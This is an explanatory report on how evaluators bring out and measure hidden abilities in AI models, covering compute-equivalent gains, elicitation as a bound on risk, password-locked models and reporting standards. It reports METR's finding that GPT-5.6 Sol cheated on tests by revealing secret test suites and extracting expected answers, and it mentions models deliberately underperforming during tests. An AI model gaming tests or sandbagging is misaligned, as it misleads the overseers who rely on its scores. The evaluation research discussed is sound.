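A gain of 8 points on one test can't be compared directly with a gain of 8 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a study involving Epoch AI, converted such gains into a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

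compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique, assuming the developer spends compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

For example, Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, each on 780 billion tokens. Adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics by more than switching to the larger model did. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger one, so the gain from the prompt was equivalent to about 9 times the training compute. The prompt needed no training, but it made answers up to ten times as long.

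Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Epoch AI reports that the one-time compute they required was always below 10% of the pre-training compute and often below 0.1%. But the gains were very uneven across tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on several tests than a model trained with 20 times the compute, but it didn't improve at translation even though it had a translation tool.

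The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for reinforcement learning. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 55.2% on mathematics after reinforcement learning, while the untrained 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9%. If both were pre-trained on the same amount of text, the gain was equivalent to more than 4 times the pre-training compute. Qwen-2.5-1.5B averaged 36.1% after reinforcement learning, below the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 40.3%, so on the same assumption its gain was equivalent to less than 5 times the compute. Both figures measure the whole improvement in mathematics, of which self-correction may be only part.

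Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. The PaLM figure may be too high, because the larger model was trained on only as much text as the smaller one and probably used its compute inefficiently. The measure also fails when a technique gives a model an entirely new ability, since there may be no equivalent amount of pre-training. The researchers recommend that developers leave a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in case later techniques raise it to that level.

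### What has changed since 2024

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has made both studies out of date. OpenAI released o1 within a year of METR's experiment, and a kind of training that METR couldn't have run on GPT-4 produced large gains. METR now reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

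The amount of compute involved has also changed. xAI's chart suggests that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pre-training, whereas every technique in the review used 10% or less. Current models also come with step-by-step reasoning and tool use built in, so a gain measured against a model without them is a poor guide to what an outsider could still add. But small teams can still improve open models with short training runs, and developers have the least control over those improvements.

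### When a failed attempt can set a limit

A developer can cite a model's failures during elicitation as evidence that it is safe only if the model would also fail in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which elicitation gives an upper limit on what a model will do in use.

Part of the problem is what people might do with the model, and here the evaluator can compare its testers' labour and skill with those of the people it is worried about. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it stands in for, and it can read the same published research. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the team can repeat its tests whenever better methods appear. The comparison doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the team would have to stand in for every researcher who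 will ever work on it.

The other part is what the model might do once it is in use, when an unexpected input brings out an ability that the tests missed. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks estimates this well only under certain conditions.

The training signal has to reward the best performance the model is capable of, which people may not be able to recognise or demonstrate. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse. Self-correction has the same problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues' demonstrations of planted errors were accurate, but the models missed many errors that arose naturally.

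Training also has to work with the number of examples the evaluator can get. If each demonstration takes an expert a day to write, there may be too few to bring the ability out. The training also has to converge on a good solution. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns from its experience over a month of work. It might have picked up that ability by generalising from shorter tasks, even if training it directly on month-long tasks fails for technical reasons. Finally, the argument holds only if the model isn't deliberately performing below its ability during the test.

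Competition mathematics nearly meets the conditions on training, since problems are plentiful and an automatic check scores every answer. Even there, the training method can cause a plateau, as when rounding differences lowered the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues estimated. Long tasks without an answer key fall much further short of the conditions, so failing to bring out error correction on them is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

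Evaluators can test their elicitation method on a model they know has the ability. METR suggests using a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. If the method can't recover that skill without the password, its failure on another model is little evidence that the other model lacks the skill. Recovering it is encouraging, but Redwood Research points out that a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one that is missing for other reasons. Evaluators also can't run this test for abilities that nobody has yet seen a model display.

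### The dispute over untapped ability

Researchers disagree about how much untapped ability current models have. Those who expect a lot point to skills that are hard to score, such as running a business, because developers have put much less effort into them than into coding, which is easy to score and makes money. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the model made many mistakes, and the company thought better instructions and tools would have prevented many of them. These researchers also argue that when OpenAI released GPT-3, few people could have listed the abilities that later methods would bring out, so it isn't reassuring that nobody can name the untapped abilities of today's models.

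Others think competent post-training leaves little hidden ability for further elicitation to bring out. They cite METR's small gain over OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, and add that developers now train models directly on the kinds of tasks that evaluators use. In their experience, models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they reason badly, and scaffolding doesn't fix that. They accept that post-training may bring out less of a model's ability on messy work. For such work, they suggest assuming the model could do as well as it does on comparable tasks that can be checked automatically, which should give a cautious upper estimate.

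That estimate is sensible if the tasks are comparable, but error correction is a reason to doubt that they are. An agent writing software can learn of a mistake from a failing test, but nothing in a flawed report provides that signal, so the two tasks can take equally long and still require different skills. An evaluator who assumes equal performance would then overestimate the model's ability. That is safer than underestimating it, but the estimate might be too high to be useful.

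The arrival of reasoning models is a reason not to read too much into METR's small gain. It doesn't show that prompts and tools could have produced the same improvement, since OpenAI had to train o1. A direct test would be to give the best model from 18 months ago every current technique and compare it with the best model now. If it came close, evaluators at the time must have missed much of what the older model could do. If it stayed far behind, most of the progress since then came from better models.

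### Whether "elicited" or "taught" matters for risk

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes reachable behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can reach. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) say in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information and the resources needed are easier to predict.

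They also explain why accuracy can't distinguish the two. A latent ability and a missing one can both give a score of zero before training, and both scores can rise as training goes on. Their alternative is to measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how badly it predicts the label, in bits, and then compares the total with the final model's performance on new examples:

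excess description length = sum of the losses before each update − n × final test loss

Here n is the number of examples. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At first it guesses, so its loss is 1 bit per question. After 50 questions the loss drops to 0.1 bits and stays there. The losses add up to 145 bits. The final model's losses on the same questions would add up to 100 bits, so the difference is 45 bits. A second model makes the same improvement only after 800 questions, and its difference is 720 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the first absorbed far less information from training, which fits an ability it already largely had.

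The paper develops this for supervised training with labels, using proofs and toy examples. Applying it to reinforcement learning would take more work, because the model writes its own training text. As with Ord's count of bits per rollout, a small total doesn't prove that an ability was latent.

For a decision about releasing a model, the amount of compute needed to give it a dangerous skill matters more than whether training elicits the skill or teaches it. If 500 GPU-hours are enough, the potential harm is about the same either way. The distinction still helps predict how the compute requirement will change. The compute needed to elicit an ability can drop suddenly when somebody finds a shortcut, such as Olmo-3-7B's two opening tokens. Teaching an ability requires suitable training material, so keeping that material scarce can slow people down, at least until a stronger model can write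 it for them.

### When scoring matters more than elicitation

An evaluator can bring out a model's full ability and still get a meaningless score if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

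The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is only about four times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

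Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the resulting interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

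When a model cheats on a task, the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Better elicitation can make the cheating worse, because training against a faulty check may bring out reward hacking instead of the skill the evaluator wants to measure. Finding a hidden test suite is also an ability that matters for computer security, so a report should describe the cheating as well as exclude it from the score.

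### What a report should state

Many published evaluations leave out information needed to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a common reporting standard. In every report, the detailed list of elicitation conditions was among the weaker items. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists proper elicitation as a requirement for a valid assessment, along with consistent procedures, suitable baselines and attention to statistical uncertainty.

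The most detailed recent advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to record every change to prompts or settings, the reason for it and how the score changed. They should tune on one set of questions and report results from another that they haven't looked at. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus two to five questions for early exploration. Without this separation, an evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best one will overstate the model's ability.

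The guidance is mainly for automatically scored tests of finished models. A report on an attempt to bring out an ability by training should also cover the following points, each of which has changed a result in earlier experiments.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Method, including prompts and tools | Two opening tokens moved Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 |
| Compute for training and for answering | Training doubled the length of Qwen3-4B's answers, so each one costs more |
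| Reward and how the evaluator checked for cheating | Rewards from a coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points |
| Number of attempts | Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH-500 with one attempt and 96.2% with 256 |
| Starting checkpoint | Two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs |
| Whether the score was still rising | A longer answer limit lowered Khatri and colleagues' scores early on and raised them later |

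METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can then test this claim by trying to find one.

With these details, even a failed attempt can be informative. Suppose an evaluator reports running 400 steps of GRPO from a model's last pre-training checkpoint, with 16 rollouts per problem and software tests as the reward, using 600 GPU-hours. The trained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 40 hard tasks, and its training score hadn't risen for the last 150 steps. A reader can work out that the success rate on any one task could still be as high as 0.3%. More of the same training probably wouldn't help, but easier practice tasks or a different checkpoint might.
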